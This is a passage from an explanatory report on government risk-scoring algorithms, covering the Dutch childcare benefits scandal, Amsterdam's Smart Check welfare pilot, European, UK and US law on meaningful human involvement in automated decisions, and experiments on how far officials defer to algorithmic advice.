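Officials' own profiling produced the largest gap. A joint team called CAF, set up in 2013 to find organisers of benefit fraud, often investigated whole childcare agencies and the parents who used them. Its odds ratio in 2014 was 16.10. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that from 2013 staff searched databases to see whether claims from particular nationalities were rising, and that they added tables of nationalities to their files on suspected fraud. In two investigations they requested a list of every applicant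 with a particular nationality. The team sometimes looked up risk scores for existing suspects, but according to the tax authority it did not use the model to choose its cases.

Dienst Toeslagen found no sign that officials treated families more harshly when the model had selected them. It compared 600 childcare claims selected by the model with 600 that officials had checked because the amounts were large. Excluding cases that Dienst Toeslagen had picked because the parent was a recognised victim, 146 of 500 parents in the model's group were later recognised as victims, against 145 of 500 in the comparison group. However, officials marked more of the model's cases for "deviating treatment" (233 against 186), which meant that every later change by those parents was checked manually.

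The comparison is limited because the agency's own staff collected the data, although two outside professors reviewed the design and the results. The researchers also chose cases by outcome, so their figures cannot show whether cases selected by the model were more likely to lose the benefit. The study does support the conclusion that the process was harsh however a family entered it. Until the end of 2019 the agency applied the rules very strictly, and a parent who could not account for part of the childcare costs could lose the whole year's benefit. The national ombudsman called the approach disproportionately harsh in 2017, and an official advisory committee later concluded that the agency had deliberately overstepped the limits of enforcement.

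Amnesty International's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021) fairly describes the model as a small but important part of the scandal. Even a neutral model would have sent other families into the same process, and officials would have ruined some of them instead.

### Penalties, victims and compensation

The regulator found three violations of data protection law. The agency had kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities that it did not need, had used nationality in the risk model, and had used it in the search for organised fraud. The regulator judged the last two to be discriminatory as well as unlawful. It fined the agency 2.75 million euros for the violations (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2021), so one part of the state paid the fine to another.

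Counts of the victims differ. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by three news organisations, reports that nearly 35,000 parents were wrongly accused of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The model selected more than 80,000 people for checks on childcare or rent benefit, and the state has recognised about 5,500 of these as victims. That is about one in six of the 35,000, which again suggests that most families were harmed in ways other than being selected by the model, although the two counts use different definitions.

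The number of people compensated is also an unreliable measure of how many were wronged. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) describes an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources say that the finance ministry wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. Each received 30,000 euros or more and may keep it. Senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, and the extra cases delayed help for parents the state had wronged.

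By 2026 the ministry had assessed nearly all the parents who had applied, but many were still waiting for payment for additional damage. The government wants to make every entitled parent an offer by the end of 2027. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that it may miss this target. Parents can enter their losses on a government website and receive an offer after about a month, or tell their story to a foundation, SGH, which takes three times as long. Four out of five choose the foundation, which completes about 300 cases a month but would need to complete at least 675.

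Some of the harm is harder to repair. The government had promised to review the files of all affected children taken into care, but EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported in September that the review would not go ahead for now. In November a court in The Hague held the state liable for damage suffered by one victim's children. Three members of parliament, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, have since raised the ruling with the government in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026).

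### Amsterdam's attempt to do better

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019. A caseworker reads each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the home unannounced. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases. The city wanted a model to do the first screening so that investigators would examine fewer applicants and find errors in a larger share of their applications. It expected to save 2.4 million euros a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

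The designers chose a readable model called an explainable boosting machine. It learns a separate curve for each feature and adds up the contributions, so anyone can see how much an applicant's assets, for example, raised the score. Smart Check used 15 features, including past benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they can stand in for ethnic origin. Smart Check labelled applications that scored above 0.56 "investigation-worthy".

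According to *Researchworthiness*, Amsterdam's public entry for Smart Check in its Algorithm Register, three people would handle a flagged application. One employee would check whether it needed investigation, another would investigate, and a third would decide on the benefit. Staff received training and written instructions to guard against automation bias. The city published the entry before the European Union adopted its registration rules for high-risk systems.

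The training data were a weaker point because the model learned from 3,400 past investigations and could pick up any prejudice in how caseworkers had chosen and judged those cases. More than half of the cases had the label "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only around 7 per cent of people. City staff also admitted that the label depended on subjective interpretation.

### Choosing a definition of fairness

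The city had to decide what equal treatment would mean in numbers. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the technical part of the journalists' investigation, gives results for the first version of the model on four common measures:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 35% | 53% |
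| Share of flags that were wrong | 40% | 33% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 14% | 18% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 26% | 44% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on three of the four measures. Innocent non-Dutch applicants were much more likely to be flagged than innocent Dutch applicants. Only the accuracy of the flags suggested that the model was unfair to Dutch applicants, since it was wrong more often when it flagged them.

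The city decided to equalise, across groups, the share of all applicants whom the model wrongly flagged. It reasoned that a needless investigation harms the person investigated, and that every group should bear an equal part of this burden. But equalising this share can widen the gap between groups in the accuracy of the flags, because the share of applicants wrongly flagged equals the share flagged multiplied by the share of flags that are wrong. Suppose the model still flagged 53 per cent of non-Dutch applicants but wrongly flagged only 14 per cent, the same as for Dutch applicants. About 26 per cent of its flags for non-Dutch applicants would then be wrong, against 40 per cent for Dutch applicants, and the gap in accuracy would have doubled.

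A city can avoid this only by flagging both groups at the same rate. If one group has more faulty applications, the city would then miss more of them in that group, and better programming can't remove this conflict.

### Reweighting the data

In 2022 the city ran the model on about a year of recent applications and had experts re-examine the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14 per cent more likely than women. The city also tested its caseworkers in the same way and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

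To correct the model, the team reweighted the training data, making some past cases count more than others so that group membership was no longer correlated with the outcome. Suppose the data include 50 Western applicants, 20 of them investigation-worthy, and 50 non-Western applicants, 30 of them investigation-worthy. If each of the 20 counts as 1.25 cases and each of the 30 as 0.83, both groups have the equivalent of 25 investigation-worthy cases. The remaining 30 Western applicants then count as 0.83 each, and the remaining 20 non-Western applicants as 1.25. A model trained on the weighted data is less likely to treat features common among non-Western applicants as warning signs.

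The correction seemed to work. Afterwards, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same share of wrongful flags, and in internal tests the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had corrected only for nationality. Lighthouse Reports found that full-time parents, who were already wrongly flagged more often than others, fared even worse after the correction. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that equal averages could also hide unfairness to smaller groups, such as women with a migration background.

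### The objections of welfare recipients

Amsterdam consulted its data protection officer, a city privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved the plan. The Participation Council, whose 15 members included welfare recipients and their advocates, did not approve it. The council first heard about the plan in autumn 2021, two years after design work had begun. "We wanted to know, is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" said one member, Anke van der Vliet.

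In response to the council's comments, the city reduced the number of features in the model and dropped some that could cause bias, including age. After three meetings, however, the council's members still opposed the project. In March 2022 they wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. They argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

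The city could answer that it was looking for honest mistakes as well as fraud, and that such mistakes also leave people in debt. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed because there was "too much emotion" about the benefits system. But proportionality is a reasonable legal and moral objection, and a bias test doesn't address it, because a model could flag every group at the same rate and still put too many people under suspicion to find a few cases.

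The city had asked the council how to build the tool, not whether to build it. The elected city council had even less say, since its members learned of Smart Check in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to start. Later research suggests that such distrust is hard to repair at the end of a project. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that giving benefit recipients a right of appeal only slightly increases their trust in AI decisions, and it recommends involving vulnerable groups during development.

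### The pilot

Smart Check processed nearly 1,600 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023. The city had decided in advance to judge the model on whether it treated groups fairly and whether it picked out problem cases better than caseworkers did.

Smart Check was supposed to reduce the number of investigations but increased it, while the share of investigations that found a problem barely changed. Bias also returned, in the opposite direction. Women were now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than foreigners. Caseworkers had also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

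The excess investigations probably resulted from setting the threshold too low, at 0.56, since most of the training cases had been worth investigating and most real applications were not. The city could have raised the threshold. Lighthouse Reports found it harder to explain why the bias had reversed. Chance may have played a part, since dividing 1,600 applications by group and outcome leaves fairly small numbers. Whatever the reason, fairness in the test data had not carried over to new applicants.

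The accounts also disagree about how the pilot was run. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a human reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. If Lighthouse is right, the pilot could show that the model was biased but not whether it was more biased than the caseworkers.

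De Koning's team asked for about 12 more months to improve the model. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the project instead. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimates it spent about 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 euros for Deloitte.

### Did the safeguards work, or was the idea wrong?

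Smart Check had many of the safeguards for officials and applicants that the childcare model lacked. Employees could see why an application had a high score and were told to question the score. The city also measured errors by group, and it found the problem within a few months of live use. The benefits agency used its model for more than six years and had to stop because the model broke data protection law.

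On this evidence, the safeguards arguably worked. The city treated the project as an experiment, set conditions for success, and stopped when the results were bad. It also gave journalists the code and ran their tests on its own data, so outsiders could check its conclusions.

Yet most of the safeguards had wrongly cleared the model for use, including the impact assessments, the consultants and the bias test on old data. Only the live trial exposed the failure, and during it the city investigated some people without good reason. Ending the project then required a politician who was willing to write off the money. A city that had skipped the pilot could have cited the same paperwork as proof that its model was fair. The Algorithm Register entry, last changed in September 2025, still lists among the tool's advantages more equal treatment and better selection than by staff.

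De Zwart and the Participation Council concluded instead that the city had used every tool of responsible AI on something it should not have attempted. De Zwart doubts that a government has the right to use data about past behaviour to judge what a citizen will do, and asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. A Dutch state commission against discrimination has also urged the government to stop data-driven fraud profiling, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026).

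Even under this position, somebody still has to choose whom to investigate. Dienst Toeslagen argues that it cannot check every claim by hand, and by late 2024 it was testing a new selection model for rent benefit. Random checks would spread the burden evenly but would probably find fewer errors. Amsterdam went back to screening by caseworkers, which the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". Van der Vliet was not persuaded by the comparison, because her council had always said that the existing system discriminated too.

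The pilot cannot settle this disagreement, because the model led to more investigations without finding more errors per investigation, and no one would want such a tool. If it had passed both tests, supporters would have had good grounds to prefer it to the caseworkers, but the Participation Council's objection about proportionality would have been just as strong. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the city council, thinks elected politicians should decide such questions, including what kind of profiling is justified. They would also need to know how caseworkers perform without the model. Amsterdam promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but had postponed it several times by mid-2025.

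## Laws that require a human decision-maker

Amsterdam planned to have an employee decide on any benefit application that Smart Check flagged, and officials decided the claims that the childcare benefits model selected. Under European data protection law, the strictest rules on automated decisions do not apply if a human takes a real part in the decision. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces this distinction to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from basing decisions that assess human behaviour solely on automated processing. A European directive extended the principle beyond the courts in 1995.

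### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions about people that rest "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing someone a social benefit has a legal effect. An organisation may automate such a decision if the person explicitly consents, if a contract makes it necessary, or if EU or national law authorises it. A government can therefore permit automated decisions by passing a law, which must include suitable safeguards.

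Europe's data protection authorities said in 2017 guidelines that human involvement must be meaningful, and that an organisation cannot avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee approve whatever the computer produces. They also read Article 22 as a ban that applies whether or not anyone complains, which protects the many people who never learn that a computer decided their case.

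The rule is harder to apply when one organisation calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, sells banks a score for how likely a customer is to repay a loan. An applicant who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had reached her score. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. The bank could not explain the score because it had not calculated it. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither organisation would have had to explain to the applicant how her score was calculated.

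The same reasoning could apply to a public office that buys scores from a company. A court would have to find out how officials use the score, including what else they read and how often they depart from it. The Dutch childcare model would be a difficult case because its score determined whose claims officials checked but not what they decided.

Trade secrecy is a weaker defence in Europe than it was in Wisconsin. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people subject to an automated decision are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to them. A company that claims trade secrecy must let a regulator or court weigh that claim and cannot simply refuse to answer. Eric Loomis had no comparable way to test Northpointe's claim in Wisconsin.

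Regulators can impose large penalties under Article 22. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the Dutch data protection authority fined the company for automatically suspending drivers when it suspected fraud or when customers rated them poorly. The investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022. The authority found that humans had not adequately reviewed the suspensions, and Uber said it would appeal. An agency that has a reviewer for every case is harder to judge, because an investigator must establish what the reviewer contributed.

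### The EU AI Act and automation bias

The EU's AI Act, which lawmakers adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their risk, and its rules on oversight apply even when a human makes the decision. Its list of high-risk uses includes deciding who is eligible for public benefits and helping judges to interpret facts and apply the law. Under Article 14, developers must design such systems so that the people who oversee them can do the following:

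- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system safely.

An agency that uses the system must assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces, the Act generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

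Article 14's duties concern what overseers are able to do. It doesn't specify what share of errors they must catch, and people who are fully aware of automation bias can still be subject to it. An agency could formally comply by training its staff and giving them an override button, even if they approved nearly all of the system's outputs.

Article 86 may help the people affected more directly. When an agency relies on the output of a listed high-risk AI system to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, that person has a right to a clear explanation of the system's role. The right applies even if the decision isn't solely automated, so an agency can't avoid it by adding a human reviewer.

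The Act also exempts listed systems that do not materially influence the outcome of a decision, such as those that only perform a preparatory task. The exemption does not cover systems that profile individuals. A risk score for benefit claimants would therefore remain high-risk even if the agency described it as only background information.

Most of these requirements do not apply yet. Amendments in 2026 postponed the high-risk duties for these uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Older systems are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must eventually comply. As adopted in 2024, the Act gives suppliers and authorities until 2 August 2030 to make the changes. A welfare office could therefore use an older tool for several more years before the tool had to meet Article 14, although the GDPR already applies.

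### Meaningful human involvement in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since relaxed it. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* inserted Articles 22A to 22D, which have allowed organisations to automate most significant decisions since 5 February 2026. Organisations must inform the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply when the decision uses sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

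The safeguards apply only if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. The Act doesn't define the phrase, but it requires organisations to consider how far they reached the decision by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Ministers can also specify, in regulations approved by Parliament, whether a particular arrangement counts as meaningful involvement. A future government could use this power to tighten the standard or to approve a weak form of review.

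The Act sets a lower standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions fall outside the rules on automation if a human has the opportunity to accept, reject or influence the result, even if nobody uses it. The police may withhold the safeguards for reasons such as preventing crime, provided that a person takes a meaningful part in reconsidering the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

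The regulator, the ICO, warns in its draft guidance *What is ADM?* (2026) that organisations may look for human involvement at the wrong point. It gives the example of a hospital whose algorithm sorts arriving patients by urgency. If staff simply follow the sorting, the hospital has automated a significant decision. A hospital that looked only at treatment would find doctors involved throughout and overlook the decision about who waits.

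Consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*. The Information Commission took over the regulator's work in September. Its November report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still described the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. Public bodies have had to apply the new standard for months without final guidance on what it means.

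There are signs that organisations misjudge whether their human involvement is meaningful. The regulator's draft impact assessment of May 2026 refers to evidence that they implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The legal blog Inside Privacy reports that the regulator also examined recruitment software. Many employers told the regulator that their tools only supported decisions, but it found that there was often no meaningful human involvement. A public body could make the same mistake about its own software, although these findings concern employers.

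### A duty to ask whether the tool works

The safeguards in Article 22C do not apply if an official is meaningfully involved in the decision, even when AI strongly influenced the result. Huq (2026) argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that an older rule of English public law can fill this gap. The rule comes from a 1970s dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council dropped a plan to replace its grammar schools, which select their pupils. The education secretary ordered the council to carry out the plan, believing that it could not select pupils in time because teachers were threatening not to cooperate.

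Lord Diplock, one of the judges, asked whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without them. Huq proposes that an authority that relies on an AI recommendation must likewise make reasonable inquiries into both the facts of the case and whether the system is suitable and reliable. These inquiries should be more extensive when the authority relies more heavily on the system.

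Courts intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. Showing that further inquiries would have been sensible is not enough. The legal scholar Paul Craig has questioned whether this standard is demanding enough for AI and suggested closer scrutiny where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because facts about a system's reliability become essential to a rational decision once an authority relies on that system.

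The proposal covers the decisions that data protection law leaves out. It also makes the authority responsible for understanding its tool, which a single caseworker could hardly investigate. But a claimant can raise the point only after discovering that AI played a part, and the right to information in Article 22C does not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement.

English law also forbids officials from giving up discretion that Parliament has granted them. The law firm Pinsent Masons gives the example of an official who may choose among several outcomes but starts only accepting or rejecting an algorithm's recommendation. That official has unlawfully narrowed the choice, even if they consider each recommendation carefully.

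### Poland's job centres

A formal power to override a computer may have little practical effect. From 2014, staff at Polish job centres asked unemployed people a standard set of questions, and software used the answers to place each person in one of three categories. The category determined what help they could get, and people rated furthest from employment had the fewest options. Clerks could change the category, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases.

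That figure alone doesn't prove that the clerks had stopped thinking. The categories might nearly always have been right, or clerks might have lacked the time to question them or feared having to justify a change. Clerks could also influence the category without overriding it, through how they recorded an ambiguous answer. Whatever the explanation, the software's first category was almost always final, yet the system would have satisfied a law that required only that a human be able to change it.

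Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in June 2018. It held that the constitution required parliament to set out by statute what personal data the profiling would use, but the government had done this by ministerial regulation. The judges therefore did not need to decide whether the clerks' review was genuine. The government abandoned the profiling in 2019.

### Human review as a way out of the rules

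In the United States, the presence of a human reviewer can determine whether a federal agency has to apply safeguards. A government-wide policy of April 2025 sets minimum requirements for "high-impact" AI, including an impact assessment, staff training and a chance for affected people to appeal. A system is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect rights or safety.

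The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs border and immigration enforcement, has classed several of its tools as not high-impact even though the policy presumes that they are. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) quotes DHS as saying that its staff do not rely fully on the tools' outputs when they decide or act. One of these tools, a surveillance tower, detects people, vehicles and animals near the border and alerts agents. DHS says the AI "merely alerts to the presence of an item".

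Froude, an analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, replies that people cannot review an output without being influenced by it. This argument is too broad, because all information influences the people who read it, and almost any tool would then count as a principal basis for some decision. DHS is also right that an agent, not a tower, decides whether to arrest someone.

Froude's point about the towers is more convincing. Agents can't watch the whole border, so they go only where the system has detected something. The alert is therefore the principal basis for sending armed officers to a particular place, even though it may not be the principal basis for an arrest, and the encounter that follows can seriously affect a migrant. DHS seems to have considered human involvement in the arrest and overlooked the decision to send officers, much like the hospital that considers treatment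 and overlooks triage.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, as the GDPR does. Another 14, including the Loomis ruling and documents about the Allegheny child protection tool, stress that officials must keep their discretion. The remaining seven require human input to be "meaningful", but none defines the term precisely.

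Green argues that all three approaches assume people can recognise when an algorithm is wrong, which most research suggests they do badly. This task may be harder than the one the official had before, because an agency usually buys a tool expecting it to predict better than its staff, and then asks the same staff to detect its mistakes. Green acknowledges some contrary evidence from Allegheny County, where staff overrode many of their tool's errors.

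Green also objects that the promise of oversight makes a poor tool seem acceptable. Some guidance advises officials to disagree with a system regularly, since a reviewer who always agrees may be adding nothing. Green argues that if an algorithm is safe only when people override it often, the agency should improve it or stop using it. An override quota would also be a bad test of oversight, because staff could meet it by rejecting good recommendations. In Loomis, the judges hoped that risk scores would improve sentencing, yet they approved the use of this score because it had supposedly made no difference to the sentence, which would mean it had not improved the sentence either.

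Even perfect human review would not answer the objection that some systems should not be used at all. Reviewers could correct every wrong match a facial recognition system made, and some people would still think the police should not be scanning faces. Good oversight might even make such a system harder to oppose.

Green would replace this reliance on individual reviewers with what he calls institutional oversight, which has two stages. In the first, the agency must justify in writing why it should use the algorithm at all. Some uses would be prohibited outright. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm has proved in rigorous tests:

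| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Algorithm is not trustworthy** | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **Algorithm is trustworthy** | The algorithm mainly decides, perhaps under supervision | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit |

If people will work with the algorithm, the agency must also show that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests testing it on members of the public, who are cheap and quick to recruit, and then on the professionals who will use it. The agency would keep monitoring results after launch, for example by checking whether staff override the tool more often for one racial group than another.

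In the second stage, the public or an elected body must approve the plan before the agency may proceed. Green models this stage on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to publish a report on any surveillance technology they want to use, discuss it at an open meeting and get the city council's consent.

Amsterdam followed part of Green's procedure by testing Smart Check before adopting it permanently, but it never asked the elected council or welfare recipients whether to build it. Under that procedure, the dispute over whether to score applicants at all would have come first.

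However, democratic approval may not protect welfare claimants and migrants, who are often few and unpopular, because a majority might vote for a tool that burdens only them. Prohibitions would give these groups some protection, but someone would still have to decide what to prohibit. Green's procedure is better at holding leaders accountable for a decision than at ensuring that the decision is fair.

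### Who takes the blame?

Green also worries about who gets blamed after a mistake. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because a facial recognition system had wrongly matched him to a suspect. The three companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators, whose work the chief called "sloppy", and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. The chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The investigators should have checked the match, but others had chosen to buy the system and use it in a largely Black city, even though such software was known to perform poorly on Black faces.

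In 2019 the researcher Madeleine Elish called a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the passengers by absorbing the force of a crash. A human operator can similarly protect the organisation and the manufacturer by absorbing the blame for a system that the operator could not really control. Requiring an official to sign every decision may therefore make accountability worse, because it ensures that a junior employee can always be punished.

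Schmitz and Bryson accept this danger but deny that AI makes it inevitable. In their view, an ethics sink appears when people treat a machine as if it could bear responsibility, and so fail to notice that nobody does. Responsibility in a bureaucracy depends on people who change their behaviour because they fear losing their jobs, standing or freedom. Penalties can't be relied on to affect software in this way, because its operator can delete or rewrite whatever makes it respond to them. Responsibility must therefore stay with humans, and whether it does depends on how the institution and the AI system are designed.

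Their three conditions for legitimate use are human accountability, verification by staff, and no damage to the agency's legitimacy or its care for the public interest. The people held accountable must have real discretion, unlike someone in a moral crumple zone, who has only the risk of punishment. Staff must be able to check outputs within a stated margin of certainty. Legitimacy means faithfully carrying out what elected lawmakers have decided, and care for the public interest includes preserving the state's long-term ability to serve the public.

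The Polish profiling system does badly on all three. Clerks were formally in charge, but they changed so few categories that it is doubtful the job allowed them much discretion. The people who wrote the questions and set the scoring had far more influence over the result, and jobseekers never met them. On legitimacy, the Tribunal found that the government had made choices that belonged to parliament.

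Verification was perhaps the hardest condition to meet. A person the system placed in the lowest category received less help and might stay unemployed for that reason. The category would then look correct even if the person could have found work with a training course. No clerk could have detected this from a single file.

This problem affects many public uses of AI. Schmitz and Bryson's example of a system that staff can verify is software that marks where two documents disagree. An official can read both documents and see whether it is right without understanding the model's calculations. But with a prediction, such as a 70 per cent chance that someone will be out of work in a year, an official cannot tell from the file or the eventual outcome whether 70 was the correct figure. The agency's statisticians and managers have to check the tool by comparing many scores with many outcomes. For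 predictions, Schmitz and Bryson's condition therefore leads to much the same conclusion as Green's argument, which is that the institution must establish that the tool works before it asks a clerk to answer for the result.

Poland's system also supports Schmitz and Bryson's claim about design. Its software scored answers to a questionnaire and used no machine learning, so the technology didn't prevent the government from publishing the scoring, giving clerks more time or letting jobseekers appeal. But agencies don't always want to be accountable, and a ministry trying to ration help may find it convenient that nobody can say who refused a jobseeker. Schmitz and Bryson hope to make unaccountable designs look plainly negligent, but someone outside the agency would still need the power to reject them.

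### When every office has the same outlook

The political theorist Bernardo Zacka has argued that public services benefit from employing people with different moral dispositions. One caseworker is quick to notice hardship, another is strict about the rules, and a third tries to treat everyone with the same detachment. They correct one another, and sometimes one questions an instruction that the others would have followed. Replacing them with an AI system risks losing these benefits, even if the system is accurate and someone answers for it.

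Vredenburgh worries that AI would erode the variety of dispositions among officials. On this account, an AI system resembles the most detached kind of official, and installing the same system everywhere would spread a single disposition through the whole service. Schmitz and Bryson think this worry may be too mild, because a commercial system could also favour its supplier's interests. They add that a service with less variety and independence might be less able to resist an extreme government.

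Suppose one of ten clerks in an office gives no weight to an applicant's duty to care for a sick parent. About a tenth of applicants with that duty are at risk, and colleagues may notice that this clerk's decisions differ from theirs. If staff follow a national system that ignores caring duties, every applicant who has them is at risk, and there are no differing decisions to reveal the problem.

Variety among officials is also unfair in one respect, because an applicant who meets a strict clerk gets less than one who meets a sympathetic clerk. Governments often buy algorithms to stop this. Vredenburgh's worry is therefore weakest where the law leaves little to judgement, such as calculating a benefit from a known income. It is stronger where officials must interpret vague words like "hardship" or "neglect", since reasonable people disagree about these and the law has left room for them to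 do so. Schmitz and Bryson think an agency can keep that variety if it values differences among its staff, protects their autonomy and employs enough of them to cope with a crisis, though the last will be difficult for an agency that buys AI mainly to cut staff.

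## Experiments on deference to algorithmic advice

Laws that require a human decision-maker rely on that person to notice when the computer is wrong. Office records rarely show whether people notice because, as in the Polish job centres, nobody knows how many of the computer's outputs should have been changed. In an experiment, researchers control what participants see, so they can present advice that conflicts with other evidence and count how many participants follow it.

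### Three Dutch experiments

*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments on deference to algorithmic advice, conducted in the Netherlands with 2,854 participants in total. The idea for them came from the case of Sarah Wysocki, a well-regarded American teacher who lost her job because of an algorithmic score.

Participants imagined that they sat on the board of a Dutch secondary school, as parents and other lay people sometimes do. The school had hired three teachers for a trial period and could keep only two. For each teacher, participants saw a short written assessment by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. About half the participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and the rest read that consultants had. Everyone read that the scores had proved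 95 per cent accurate.

The scores always conflicted with the written assessments. The three teachers received scores of 4, 6 and 8. The teacher who received the 4 had a positive or mixed assessment, and one of the other two had the negative assessment. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc counted participants as following the score if they dismissed the teacher with the 4.

| Experiment | Participants | Followed the algorithm | Followed the consultants | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
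|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% | 0.96 (0.58 to 1.58) |
| March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% | 1.16 (0.75 to 1.80) |
| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% | 0.54 (0.34 to 0.83) |

Whether the score came from the algorithm or the consultants made no detectable difference to how readily citizens followed it. Civil servants followed the algorithm less readily than the consultants. In every group, between 77 and 89 per cent of participants dismissed the teacher with the worst written assessment.

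The civil servants took the survey a few weeks after the childcare benefits scandal had brought down the Dutch government, and a third of them mentioned the scandal when asked about algorithms in public bodies. The 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms followed the algorithm's advice almost as often as the consultants' advice (6.9 against 8.8 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance). Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that the scandal, rather than a general dislike of algorithms, made the civil servants wary.

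### Do people follow a score more when it fits a stereotype?

Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the person concerned. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for it in the March 2020 experiment by varying the name of the teacher with the score of 4. Some participants saw a typical Dutch surname and others saw "El Amrani", which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 8.6 per cent dismissed the teacher with the Dutch name and 12.3 per cent dismissed El Amrani, an odds ratio of 1.50.

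This evidence is fairly weak. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had predicted the direction of the effect and used a one-sided test, which gave a p-value of 0.042, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. A two-sided test, which also allows for an effect in the opposite direction, gives 0.083. The choice of test matters because the civil servants later showed the opposite effect, dismissing El Amrani less often than the teacher with the Dutch name (5.0 against 8.3 per cent).

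The results also look different when the two sources of advice are separated:

| Who decided, and whose score they saw | Dismissed the low scorer with a Dutch name | Dismissed the low scorer named El Amrani |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens, algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Citizens, consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants, algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, consultants | 10.7% | 7.1% |

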